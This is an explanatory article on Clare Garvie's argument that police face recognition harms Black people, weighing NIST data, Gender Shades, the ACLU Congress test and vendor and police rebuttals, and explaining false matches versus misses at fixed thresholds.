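# Clare Garvie on racial bias and accuracy disparities in face recognition

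## Garvie's argument that face recognition harms Black people twice

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and scores how alike they are. Police in the United States use it to identify people in security camera footage or people they have stopped in the street. Clare Garvie, an American privacy lawyer, has argued since 2016 that this harms Black people twice, because the software misidentifies them more often than it does white people and because they are overrepresented in the mugshot databases that police search. Companies that sell the software and many police officials reply that her evidence is old and that accuracy has improved. A wrong match can lead to a wrongful arrest. The Federation of American Scientists reported in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* that at least nine such arrests had been documented in the US by March 2026,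 most of them of Black people.

Garvie holds a law degree from Georgetown University and worked for years at the law school's Center on Privacy & Technology, a think tank. In 2016 she and Jonathan Frankle, the center's staff technologist, wrote about racial bias in face recognition for The Atlantic. That October, they and Alvaro Bedoya, who ran the center, published a much longer report, *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016). They drew on records requests to more than 100 police agencies and estimated that police could search the faces of over 117 million American adults, about one in two. Dozens of civil rights groups signed a letter warning that safeguards barely existed, according to The Intercept's *Study: Lack of Face Recognition Oversight Threatens Privacy of Millions* (2016).

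Two more reports followed in 2019: *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, on the poor images that police feed into searches, and *America Under Watch*, on live camera surveillance. Garvie testified to Congress on May 22 of that year, at the hearing published as the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Her last long report for Georgetown was the Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science* (2022). By the time it came out, she had moved to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). NACDL lists her as Training and Resource Counsel at its Fourth Amendment Center, where she trains defense lawyers to deal with new surveillance technology.

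### How a police search works

In face recognition, a one-to-one comparison checks whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. A one-to-many search compares one photo with every photo in a database to find who it may show. Garvie writes almost entirely about one-to-many searches because police run this kind in investigations.

The search starts with a probe photo, the picture of the unknown person. It may be a still from a security camera, an image from social media or a snapshot that an officer takes during a stop. The software finds the face in the picture, then scales, rotates and aligns it so that every face sits in the same position. It converts features of the face, such as the position of the eyes or the texture of the skin, into numbers. Then it compares those numbers with the numbers for every face in the gallery, the database of identified faces, and gives each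 comparison a similarity score. Some galleries hold only mugshots, while others also include driver's license photos.

A score measures only how alike two faces are, so the system needs a rule for which faces to show the police. It can report every face that scores above a set threshold, which may mean many faces or none, or it can report a fixed number of top-scoring faces, however low their scores. A human then reviews the ranked faces, called a candidate list. At the time of *The Perpetual Line-Up*, the FBI's system returned between two and 50 mugshots for each search. The reviewer picks a face or rejects them all, and the police investigate whoever the reviewer picked. Garvie and colleagues found that most agencies with a written policy told officers to treat the pick as a lead, never as the sole basis for an arrest.

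In a false match, or false positive, the system links photos of two different people, which can put an innocent person under suspicion. In a miss, or false negative, it fails to link two photos of the same person. A miss mainly helps the guilty, though it can indirectly harm others when the system returns a fixed-length list. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

Searching a larger gallery produces more false matches. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. A single comparison at a passport gate would almost never produce a false match, but a search of 25 million photos, about the size of the FBI's mugshot gallery in 2016, would produce around 25.

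Researchers call a difference in an error rate between groups, such as races or sexes, a demographic differential. It can occur in misses, false matches, or both. Software that misses Black suspects more often does not necessarily produce more false matches among Black people, and much of the dispute over Garvie's evidence comes from treating the two kinds of error as one.

### The argument in 2016

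The chapter on racial bias in *The Perpetual Line-Up* has four premises:

1. Face recognition algorithms perform worse on Black people than on white people.
2. Police stop, investigate and arrest Black people at higher rates, so they will probably run more searches on them too.
3. Arrests supply the mugshots, so Black people are overrepresented in the gallery.
4. A human often makes the final choice from the candidate list, and people are worse at recognizing faces of other races, so the reviewer may put human bias back into the result.

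Garvie and colleagues concluded from these claims that police may overuse face recognition on "the segment of the population on which it underperforms". Only the claim about accuracy depends on the algorithm. The others rest on arrest patterns and human eyesight, and would hold even if the software were equally accurate for all races.

The accuracy claim also had the least support. It rested mainly on a 2012 study with an FBI co-author, which found that the software missed Black people more often. A 2011 study found that algorithms developed in East Asia did better on East Asian faces and Western ones did better on white faces, but it had no separate results for Black people. So the best evidence in 2016 was about missed matches, while Garvie feared that innocent people would be investigated.

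Garvie and her co-authors tried to explain how failing to find an offender can harm innocent people. Many systems return a fixed number of candidates no matter how bad the matches are. If the software fails to rank the real offender near the top, innocent people move up the list, and the police may investigate one of them.

That reasoning is sound, but only if the system has no threshold or a low one, the offender is in the gallery, and the reviewer does not notice that the best candidate is a poor match. If everyone appears in the gallery once, at least 49 people on a list of 50 candidates are the wrong person, so missing the offender adds only one more. The miss is dangerous because it removes the one face that might have drawn the reviewer's attention away from the others.

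How much of the whole argument survives a better algorithm? It helps to write the thing out. For an innocent person, the risk of coming under suspicion in a given search is roughly

*risk = g × f × h*

where *g* is the chance that their photo is in the gallery, *f* is the chance that the software then wrongly matches it to the probe photo, and *h* is the chance that a human reviewer accepts the match. This is a simplification of Garvie's argument and not a formula of hers, but it separates the parts. Suppose that Black people are three times as likely as white people to be in the gallery and that the software is twice as likely to match them falsely. With equal treatment by reviewers, their risk is six times as high.

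If the vendor removes the racial gap in *f* and also cuts the rate to a tenth of what it was for white people, the risk to a Black person falls to a twentieth of its old level. It is still three times the risk to a white person, because the gallery has not changed. Someone counting wrongful accusations will say the better algorithm has removed most of the harm, while someone comparing the races will say half of the disparity remains. Both would be right, and much of the later argument between Garvie and her critics follows this pattern.

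The gallery figure in that example is invented, but a gap of about that size is plausible where people are added to the gallery when they are arrested. In the eight states and counties that Garvie and colleagues tabulated, Black people's share of arrests was two to five times their share of the population.

Garvie and her co-authors rejected the obvious remedy of searching driver's license photos, which reflect the population better. They wanted mugshots to remain the default gallery because a license gallery puts millions of people who aren't suspected of anything into a permanent line-up. As a partial remedy, they proposed removing people from mugshot galleries if courts had cleared them or prosecutors had dropped their charges. That would help slightly, but it wouldn't change the racial imbalance among convictions. They conceded that face recognition "presents some problems for which there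 are no easy answers".

### Who had tested for bias

*The Perpetual Line-Up* also documented how little anyone had tested face recognition for racial bias. In spring 2016, its authors interviewed engineers at two of the leading companies that sold the software to police, and neither company could point to such a test. The engineers said they trained their software on diverse photos and assumed this produced unbiased results.

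Nobody outside the companies was regularly testing for racial bias either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit, had run competitions every three or four years since the mid-1990s and had examined racial bias once. Police departments did not push for such tests. San Francisco's department demanded an error rate of 1% or lower, copies of all earlier NIST results and regular retesting, but did not ask vendors about error rates by race. Seattle's police assured the public that their system "does not see race".

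Software can have this flaw without anyone intending it. An algorithm learns from example photos and works best on the kinds of faces in those photos. Several experts told the Georgetown team that the software had more trouble with darker skin because it relied on color contrast to pick out features. A cruder problem appeared in a 2014 handbook for Pennsylvania's system, which told users to choose a category when building a three-dimensional model of a face. The menu offered Asian, Caucasian and Middle Eastern options, plus a generic man and woman, but no Black or Latino ones.

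Most of these are engineering faults that can be fixed, so the accuracy premise is the most likely to go out of date. For the same reason, the absence of testing in 2016 was evidence of neglect but not, by itself, of bias.

At the 2019 hearing, Representative Ayanna Pressley asked Garvie whether independent testing for racially biased error rates was still lacking. Garvie answered that NIST had begun to look at differences by race and by gender, but not yet at the two combined. NIST published results of that kind later that year, and MIT Technology Review reported that false matches in one-to-many searches were worst for Black women.

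### The argument in 2019

Garvie summarized the racial argument in her opening statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. She said that police surveillance falls disproportionately on communities of color, that mugshot galleries overrepresent them, and that the software's accuracy varies with the race of the person being searched for, with a risk of more misidentifications of African Americans. She concluded that the consequences of mistakes would fall disproportionately on Black people and that police use of the technology might not be compatible with equal protection under the law.

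Garvie now supported the part of her argument about who is searched with a finding that San Diego officers had used the software on African Americans as much as 2.5 times as often as on other people. She gave no denominator in her oral statement, so the figure does not show whether police searched Black people more than their share of stops or arrests would predict. Still, heavy use on Black people was no longer only inferred from arrest rates, as it had been in 2016.

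The type of search determines whom a false match endangers. In an investigation, the probe photo shows an unknown offender, and a false match endangers someone else whose photo is in the gallery. In a street stop, the officer photographs the person stopped, and a false match ties that person to a stranger's record. San Diego's police had used the technology in street stops since 2012, and within two years more than 800 officers from 28 agencies had it on mobile devices. If the San Diego figure reflects such stops, then Black residents ran the risk of a false match more often simply because officers photographed them more often. Representative Jimmy Gomez told the committee that a driver wrongly matched to a violent felon might step out of the car to face seven officers with their guns drawn.

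Garvie was less specific about misidentification. She said that studies "continue to show" differences by race but named none of them in her statement. The best-known figures of the day came from another witness, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, who described her tests of how often commercial software guessed a person's gender wrongly. Guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a gallery, so the error rates of over 30% that she reported for darker-skinned women were not rates of false matches in police searches, though listeners could easily have thought they were.

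Garvie dropped the biased human reviewer from the three-part list and focused her case on how police use the software, the subject of *Garbage In, Garbage Out*. New York police, unable to find a match for a man who had stolen beer from a store, had run a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson instead. They had also pasted eyes or mouths from other people's photos onto a suspect's face. Agencies in at least six jurisdictions had submitted drawings instead of photos. In Garvie's example from the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the software gave one man a confidence score of 90% and another a score of 70%, and the police charged the second man.

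These cases gave Garvie an answer to the vendors before they spoke. When Representative Katie Hill asked how fast the technology was developing, Garvie said very fast, but warned that "it doesn't matter how good an algorithm gets" if police put unreliable data into it. This is too strong, since a better algorithm can get more out of a blurred photo. But no algorithm can find a beer thief from a photo of Woody Harrelson, because it can only return people who look like Harrelson.

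Bad probe photos endanger anyone in the gallery, whatever their race. They are part of Garvie's argument about race only because Black people are more likely to be in the gallery. In this sense, her case depended less on the algorithm in 2019 than it had in 2016, though she still cited the algorithm's errors.

### From regulation to a moratorium

Garvie's proposed remedies became stricter over the same period. In 2016 she and her co-authors called police use of face recognition inevitable and said they did not aim to stop it. They wanted police to have reasonable suspicion before searching mugshots and, in most cases, a court order based on probable cause before searching license photos. They also wanted NIST and face recognition companies to test for racial bias, and police departments to make such tests a condition of purchase.

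Three years later she told Congress that a moratorium on police use was "both appropriate and necessary". She wanted it to last until communities had made the decision through their legislatures instead of leaving it to the police, and she did not ask for a permanent national ban. She thought lawmakers might yet find rules that separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. San Francisco had just decided that the risks outweighed the benefits, but Garvie expected other places to decide differently. They might, for instance, allow a search when police had someone in custody and fingerprints had failed to identify them.

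One key finding of *A Forensic Without the Science*, as listed by the Center on Privacy & Technology, is that it "may be impossible to remove the risk of bias and mistake", because faces themselves carry biasing information: a person's demographic group, their expression, and the character that people read into their looks. Unlike a fingerprint examiner, who sees only ridges, someone who compares two faces sees a young Black man, or a woman who looks angry, and can't put that out of mind.

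Another finding is that the software and the human reviewer may compound each other's mistakes. The software picks a stranger out of millions because he resembles the suspect, and the reviewer then takes the resemblance as confirmation. A better algorithm would not obviously help and might even make the problem worse, since its false matches would look more like the suspect and be harder for a person to reject.

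This brought the human reviewer back into the argument, with better support than in 2016. It is still a claim about risk, and training and better procedure may make that risk small even if nobody can remove it. Eyewitnesses have the same biases, and courts have relied on them for centuries. Delegate Eleanor Holmes Norton raised that objection at the 2019 hearing, asking how a misidentification by software differs from the ones witnesses make all the time. Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that a lawyer can ask a witness how far away they stood or whether they had been drinking, but defendants seldom get the equivalent information about an algorithm.

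Defendants often do not learn that police used face recognition. Garvie told the committee that police in New York had made close to 3,000 arrests with some use of the technology and that the vast majority of those defendants had never heard about it. She told the news site Grid that her most surprising finding in researching the 2022 report was that police had used matches as probable cause for arrests. To contain the software's errors, police departments had relied for years on the rule that a match is only a lead, but some of their officers did not follow it.

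## What vendors and police reply

The companies that sell face recognition reply that Garvie relied on old studies and that the best software now recognizes Black and white people almost equally well. Police officials add that a match is only a starting point for detectives.

The Security Industry Association (SIA), the vendors' trade body, makes the fullest version of their case in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, a page it updated in July 2026. Jake Parker, who handles government relations for SIA, wrote it with David Ray, chief operating officer of Rank One Computing, a Denver company that sells face recognition. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made a similar argument in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020). Both groups take their main figures from NIST rather than from vendors, but they choose which figures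 to cite.

SIA concedes that software from before 2020 "in some cases struggled to perform consistently" across groups. Garvie wrote her 2016 and 2019 reports in that period. But SIA dismisses the evidence that critics cite most often as "irrelevant, obsolete, nonscientific or misrepresented".

### The 2012 study of misses

Garvie's accuracy claim in 2016 rested mainly on a study by Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), *Face Recognition Performance*. They sorted 102,942 mugshots from the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, by race, sex and age. Each test group had up to 8,000 people with two photos each, one as the probe and one for the gallery. The researchers ran six algorithms on the photos, including three commercial products.

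For each group, the researchers set the threshold so that an algorithm wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of strangers, then counted how often it recognized the right person. The best commercial algorithm recognized 94.4% of white people and 88.7% of Black people, and the other two had gaps of about eight and six percentage points. The best algorithm therefore missed 11.3% of Black people and 5.6% of white people, or twice as often. SIA's summary, that the algorithms were 5 to 10% less likely to retrieve the right photo of a Black person, makes the difference sound modest.

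SIA's main objection is that the algorithms predate deep learning, in which software learns from huge numbers of photos which features of a face to compare. SIA calls the difference "Stone Age versus Space Age tools". The slogan is imprecise, but face recognition has improved. Klare (2022) reported in *The Pros and Cons of Face Recognition* that misses had fallen about 50-fold across the industry in five years, with the rate of false matches held at one in a million.

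One of the study's co-authors also objected to how critics had used it. In *Race and Face Recognition Accuracy Common Misconceptions* (2019), published on the website of Rank One (now ROC), the co-author called the article "incomplete on the subject" and not sufficient as the sole source for claims of racial bias. Brendan Klare, the lead author, worked at the research firm Noblis in 2012 and later presented for Rank One in *Edge Cases in Automated Face Recognition* (2021). So the objection comes from people who know the study well, but also from a company that sells face recognition software.

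SIA has since made the quotation stronger, saying the study was "not sufficient" to support claims of bias at all. The co-author said only that nobody should rest the claim on this study alone. That is a fair criticism of *The Perpetual Line-Up*, which had little else to cite.

Critics of Garvie are also right that the study measured misses, but it does not rule out a racial disparity in false matches. Klare and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group so that every group had the same rate of false matches. If an algorithm tended to give high scores to photos of two different Black people, the researchers would have had to raise the threshold for Black faces, which would have caused extra misses. A police system with one threshold for everyone would instead produce extra false matches. The study can't show whether the algorithms it tested had this tendency.

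A commentary in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, argues that the disparities were "largely the result of a couple of technical issues", the first of them a shortage of data on minorities. Klare and colleagues were able to test the effect of training data by retraining one of their six algorithms. It recognized Black people about 5% better after training only on Black faces than after training only on white or Hispanic ones. But when they trained it on equal numbers from each group, it still did worse on Black people than on white people, as did two algorithms that used no training data. This suggests that, at least for the software of 2012, balanced data would have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

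### Gender Shades

The best-known study in the debate did not test face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that guesses whether a face is male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and classified each person's skin on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products guessed wrong at these rates:

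| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

To check whether bad photos from some countries had caused the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of consistent quality and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin tones. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misjudged the gender of 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

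SIA objects that classifying a face as male or female is a different task from judging whether two images show the same person. It adds that the software dates from 2017, and that IBM immediately disputed the result, repeated the study and reported an error rate of 3.5% instead of 35%. ROC likewise complained that people cited the study as evidence about face recognition.

Buolamwini responded to this kind of criticism in her 2019 testimony to Congress, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*. She and her colleagues had audited the companies again after they improved their products, and the software still did worst on women of color. She argued that even a gap of a few percentage points matters when companies apply the software to millions of people. She also noted that error rates in classifying gender had reached 47% for women with the darkest skin, when a coin toss would be wrong 50% of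 the time. Software that searches for one face among millions, she wrote, "must deal with much larger odds".

The follow-up audit is a good answer to IBM, since error rates can fall and still differ between groups. The argument from odds is weaker. Face comparison software does not pick at random among millions of people, and a product can be bad at judging gender but good at telling individuals apart. Buolamwini cited more direct evidence in the same testimony. A government-backed study of 11 commercial face recognition systems, published in 2019, found that they were slower and less accurate on people with darker skin.

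*Gender Shades* supports Garvie's complaint that hardly anyone had checked for bias. Large companies were selling face software that failed on a third of darker-skinned women, and apparently no customer had made them fix it. Buolamwini and Gebru also examined a set of photos that NIST had released in 2015 for testing face recognition itself. Of the 500 people in it, 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, so a company could do badly on all of them and still report a high overall score.

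The study cannot show how often a police search picks the wrong person, or whether that person is more likely to be Black. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work, but they wrote in their introduction that some systems "misidentify people of color" at high rates, citing the 2012 study of misses. Others further confused identifying people with classifying their gender. Cedric Alexander, a former police chief, quoted the error rates for gender classification when he told Congress in 2019 how accurate face recognition was.

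### The test on members of Congress

SIA also criticizes a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which did involve face recognition. The ACLU used Amazon's software to search 25,000 arrest photos for the 535 members of Congress. It got 28 false matches, of which 11, or about 40%, were people of color, who made up only 20% of Congress.

The ACLU had accepted any match scored at 80% or more. Amazon, which recommended a threshold of 99% for police investigations, ran a similar test at 99% on 850,000 images and reported no false matches. This is SIA's best point, because a low threshold produces false matches with any software. But police do not always require high scores. In Garvie's example from Washington County, Oregon, they charged a man whose match was scored at 70%.

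SIA also complains that the ACLU didn't indicate that it had put the members' own photos in the gallery, and without them any match would be wrong. This is a poor objection because police often search for someone whose photo they don't have, and then any match is wrong too.

A more serious problem is that the ACLU's test can't separate the two harms Garvie describes, biased software and a biased photo gallery. If the arrest photos included a disproportionate number of Black people, a Black member of Congress would have had more potential lookalikes in the gallery, even if the software was equally accurate for everyone.

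### What the accuracy figures measure

SIA bases its case about current software on its reading of NIST data from June 15, 2026. On US mugshots, each of the top 100 algorithms was more than 99.5% accurate for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Among the top 60, accuracy varied only between 99.7% and 99.8% from the worst group to the best. Each of the top 99 was least accurate for white men. SIA adds that the leading fingerprint algorithms score between 94.6% and 99.5% on a less demanding test.

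These figures are remarkable, but it matters which error they count. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, NIST sets a threshold that limits false matches, to one in a million for example, and then measures how often the software misses. SIA writes in places that NIST held "false negatives" to one in a million, which confuses misses with false matches, by the definitions in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*.

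An accuracy of 99.5% means that the software fails to link five in every 1,000 pairs of photos that show the same person. White men rank last because the software misses them most often. This ranking rebuts the claim that face recognition can't recognize Black people, and it overturns the 2012 result. It doesn't show who gets wrongly matched, because the curves that SIA reproduces compare the groups at equal rates of false matches.

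A group can have fewer misses but more false matches. *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race and Skin Tone* reports tests of two deep-learning algorithms at one fixed threshold, which produced more misses among white people and more false matches among African Americans. SIA's figures are therefore compatible with Garvie's fear that the software misidentifies innocent Black people more often.

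ITIF addressed false matches more directly. It acknowledged that most of the algorithms in NIST's 2019 report on demographic differentials did better on men and on people with lighter skin. But NIST lets anyone submit an algorithm, including small research groups, and ITIF argued that governments should buy only the best. NIST had called the differences in false matches in one-to-many searches "undetectable" for some of the best algorithms.

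ITIF looked at 17 leading algorithms in one-to-one comparisons. With the threshold set to produce one false match per 10,000 comparisons of white men, more than half produced three or fewer per 10,000 among Black men, Asian men and white women. At another setting, seven of the top algorithms showed no difference between those groups and white men. Neither finding covers Black women, but ITIF reports that at the second setting several algorithms falsely matched Black women or Asian women up to three times as often as white men. Even among the algorithms that defenders selected as the best, then, some have a gap in false matches, the kind of error that Garvie worries about.

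Vendors reply that a threefold difference in error rates matters little when the rates are close to zero. In an earlier paper, the Security Industry Association (2020) cited an algorithm whose false match rate was ten times as high for Black women as for white men, but still only 0.1%. This is a good answer at a passport gate, where the software makes one comparison, but a police search makes many. At 0.1%, comparing a Black woman's photo with those of 10,000 other Black women would yield about ten false matches, while the same search among white men would yield about one. Police could avoid most of these with a stricter threshold, but they would also miss more true matches.

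ITIF also estimated how the best software would perform in practice. In 2018, police in San Diego ran 25,102 searches on a gallery of 1.8 million mugshots. ITIF assumed that half of the people police searched for were in the gallery, and that the match threshold allowed one false match per 1,000 searches for people who weren't. Under those assumptions, the software would have produced 13 false matches and 33 misses in a year.

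Thirteen is a low number for so many searches, and anyone who wants to restrict the technology should take it seriously. But it depends on two generous assumptions: that San Diego's photos were as good as NIST's, and that the system returned only candidates who scored above a threshold. The FBI's system in 2016 always returned a fixed number of candidates. With a system like that, each of the roughly 12,500 searches for someone not in the gallery would have produced a list containing only the wrong people. ITIF itself says that in most cases police use the software to get a list of possible suspects for humans to review.

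### The police case

Police argue mainly that human review makes perfect software unnecessary. They say that a match is a lead, like an anonymous tip, that a trained person compares the faces and can reject every candidate, and that detectives look for other evidence before they arrest anyone. Under most of the written policies that Garvie and her colleagues collected in 2016, officers were already supposed to treat a match as a lead.

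Without face recognition, police would often rely on witnesses, who often make mistakes too. If police had to give up every source of leads that sometimes points to an innocent person, they would have none left. So the fair test is whether a match is at least as reliable as the leads it replaces, and whether officers check it as carefully. The software still has one disadvantage, which is that a search can return anyone in the gallery, including people who have never been to the city, while a witness usually points to someone who was near the crime or whom the police already suspect.

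Cedric Alexander gave the police view to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform in 2019, at the hearing where Garvie called for a moratorium. He had spent 40 years in policing and was a former president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives. He said he "kind of cringed" at talk of a complete halt, because the technology could help keep communities safe and the country still faced threats. He gave no figures for crimes solved in his opening statement.

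Alexander wanted training, supervision, written policy and openness with the public about when police use the software. He complained that software companies hand the technology to departments and the police chief ends up "being the bad guy" when something goes wrong. He called San Francisco's proposed ban an overreaction, but an understandable one given the lack of rules.

Alexander also criticized the police, saying that they used face recognition "sometimes recklessly" and that their secrecy about it bred suspicion. He and Garvie agreed that the technology needed rules, but Garvie wanted police to stop using it until legislatures had decided, and Alexander wanted them to continue while they developed standards. His position is reasonable if standards come quickly, but harder to defend if departments go on for years without them.

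ITIF said that many critics complain about accuracy but refuse to name a level that would satisfy them, which suggests that they oppose the technology for other reasons. This is partly true of Garvie, and she was open about it.

### Garvie's reply on bad photos

Garvie replied in 2019 that better software would not fix searches with bad photos. "These algorithms are not magic," she told the committee. She was referring to searches that used Woody Harrelson's photo, edited faces and drawings.

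Accuracy figures like SIA's do not apply to such searches. NIST measures how often software links two real photos of the same person, and an image of a face with someone else's mouth is not a real photo of one person. Alexander agreed with Garvie on this point, telling the committee that using software to give such images "a halo of digital certainty" was neither fact-based nor just.

Blurred or badly lit photos are a more ordinary problem. Better algorithms do help with these, but it is hard to tell how much from tests on good photos. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. In 2026 figures cited by SIA, the leading algorithm missed 0.06% of people in visa photos and 0.28% in photos taken at the border, almost five times as many. Travelers at a border are at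 least facing a camera. SIA gives no figure for stills from security cameras, which police use for many searches. The Federation of American Scientists describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, whom police arrested in 2020 for an assault he had not committed, after a search on a grainy image of a partly hidden face.

Poor photos may also bring back the racial gap in misses that has disappeared from the mugshot tests. NIST warns that poor lighting or underexposure raises the miss rate for people with dark skin. ITIF noted that in NIST's 2019 data, the software often had its lowest miss rates for Black people in mugshots but relatively high ones in border-crossing photos, possibly because those photos were underexposed. It recommended that police adopt quality standards for the photos they search with, which would also rule out using a photo of a lookalike, such as Woody Harrelson.

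## Whether false matches still fall more often on Black people

Many algorithms still falsely match Black people more often, even when the photos are good. A few developers have closed most of the gap, and their software is among the most accurate on the market. The main evidence comes from NIST and two tests that the British government commissioned in 2025.

### NIST's 2019 study

NIST published its first full study of the subject in December 2019 and cited the Georgetown report as one reason for doing it. The study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four US government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshot records gave each person's race, so for the other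 collections the researchers used country of birth as a rough proxy.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. So false matches, the error Garvie fears, varied far more between groups than misses, the error her 2016 evidence had measured.

In one-to-one comparisons of immigration photos, the algorithms wrongly matched people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia most often and people from Eastern Europe least often. The algorithms also wrongly matched women two to five times as often as men. On US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and the rates for African Americans and Asians were also elevated. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests the gap depends at least partly on how developers train their software.

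On mugshots, Black people had the lowest miss rates, the reverse of the 2012 result. White people came next, and Asians and American Indians had higher rates. Grother and colleagues warned that the ranking might have little to do with race, because people are harder to recognize when their two photos were taken further apart in time.

To test one-to-many searches, the researchers built three galleries of mugshots of people aged 20 to 40. One held 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women, another 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women, and the third 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men. They searched each gallery for people who were in it and for people who weren't. With many algorithms, the same threshold produced roughly ten times as many false matches in searches for Black women as in searches for Black men.

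But six developers, including Idemia and NEC, submitted search software with no detectable demographic difference in false matches, and NEC's algorithm was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* rightly emphasizes this result. If some developers can remove the gap without losing accuracy, it is not inherent in the technology. The association adds that the six included suppliers to the FBI and the US border agency.

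### Why both sides can quote NIST

A tester can measure a racial gap either by holding the false match rate equal for every group and comparing misses, as Klare and colleagues did, or by setting a single threshold for everyone and comparing false matches. The same software can look fair by the first measure and unfair by the second.

One example is the algorithm with a tenfold gap that SIA cited in 2020. At one threshold, it wrongly matched 0.01% of pairs of white men, 0.025% of pairs of Black men and 0.1% of pairs of Black women. A tester who wanted equal false match rates would raise the threshold for Black women until their rate also fell to 0.01%. This would eliminate the gap in false matches but add some misses. Suppose the software missed 0.3% of white men and, at the stricter threshold, 0.5% of Black women. The vendor could truthfully advertise accuracy of 99.7% for white men and 99.5%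 for Black women.

Police do not benefit from those separate thresholds. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide to its tables of search results, explains that a system normally uses one threshold because it can't reconfigure itself according to who is in the probe photo. Grother and colleagues criticized most academic studies for ignoring this, which hides differences in false matches. Comparing false matches at a single threshold is therefore the right way to answer Garvie's question.

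Like SIA's headline figures, vendors' publicity is often about misses. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*, for example, reports that in NIST's June 2023 test its software missed fewer than 0.65% of people in every group, with the false match rate at 1 in 100,000. Paravision also claims the lowest false match rate of any developer for its worst-served group. That claim is closer to what Garvie's critics need to show.

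NIST's tables for one-to-one software, last updated on March 5, 2025, list the two errors separately. For false matches, NIST sets a single threshold for each algorithm that produces three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. It compares people only with others of the same sex, age group and region of birth, then divides the worst group's rate by the best group's. A buyer can use that ratio to check a claim of equal treatment.

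### The Somali photos

SIA also argued that part of the 2019 data was flawed. One of the most accurate algorithms wrongly matched about 1% of pairs of Somalis but 0.07% of pairs of Ethiopians. The countries are neighbors, and SIA describes Ethiopia's majority as closely related to Somalis. SIA suggested that labeling errors or differences in how officials took the photos might explain the Somali figure.

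Labeling errors could certainly inflate the measured rate of false matches. If one person appears in the records under two identities, software that correctly recognizes them will seem to have confused two people. SIA offered no direct evidence that this had happened, but a fourteenfold difference between neighboring countries is odd, so the Somali figures deserve little weight.

But the gap remains when Somalia is left out. NIST also found high false match rates for West Africans and East Asians. The results for African Americans came from mugshots, where Grother and colleagues discounted labeling errors because fingerprints back up the identities.

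In the June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed a chart of false matches among men aged 20 to 35 that did not include Somalia or Ethiopia. An algorithm from Innovatrics wrongly matched about one in 1,550 pairs of men from Ghana, about 15 times the rate for pairs from Poland (one in 24,000). Innovatrics is among the developers with the most accurate one-to-one software, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

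### NIST's newer search results

NIST's guide to its one-to-many tables, updated on December 22, 2025, describes a test closer to a police search. The gallery held about 728,000 border photos of 350,000 adults born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia or East Asia. NIST searched it with 858,000 better-quality photos from application offices.

It set each threshold so that two in 1,000 searches for Eastern European women who weren't in the gallery produced a false match. In one of the guide's examples, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high, or roughly 38 in 1,000. With another algorithm, no group had more than three times the rate of Eastern European women.

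The raw figures understate how much worse the software is at telling West African women apart. The gallery held 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women, so a West African woman had fewer potential lookalikes in it. After NIST adjusted for this, the gap between the two groups ranged from fourfold to sixtyfold in its examples. In a gallery with a disproportionate number of Black people, the raw figures would overstate the gap.

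Region of birth is an imperfect substitute for race, so these results are only indirect evidence about Black Americans. But they agree with the 2019 mugshot results. NIST says leading algorithms are very accurate and "generally distribute errors unevenly across demographics", with more false matches for African and Asian faces and for women. It adds that some developers have dealt with the problem since 2019.

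Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported in 2022 on Idemia's claim that its one-to-one software had nearly identical false match rates across groups. More recently, Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* reported that the company claimed first place in NIST's mugshot searches and a top-tier result for fairness in false matches.

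Many good algorithms still have the gap in false matches, perhaps partly because of what developers compete on. Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that a prime incentive in NIST's tests was to reduce misses overall, so a developer could climb the rankings without doing anything about uneven false matches.

### The British police tests

Even if the best software has no gap, police may be using other software. Two companion reports from the National Physical Laboratory came out in October 2025. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a test of the version of Cognitec's software that police were using at the time to search the Police National Database. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* covered software that the Home Office planned to use in its own face-matching service.

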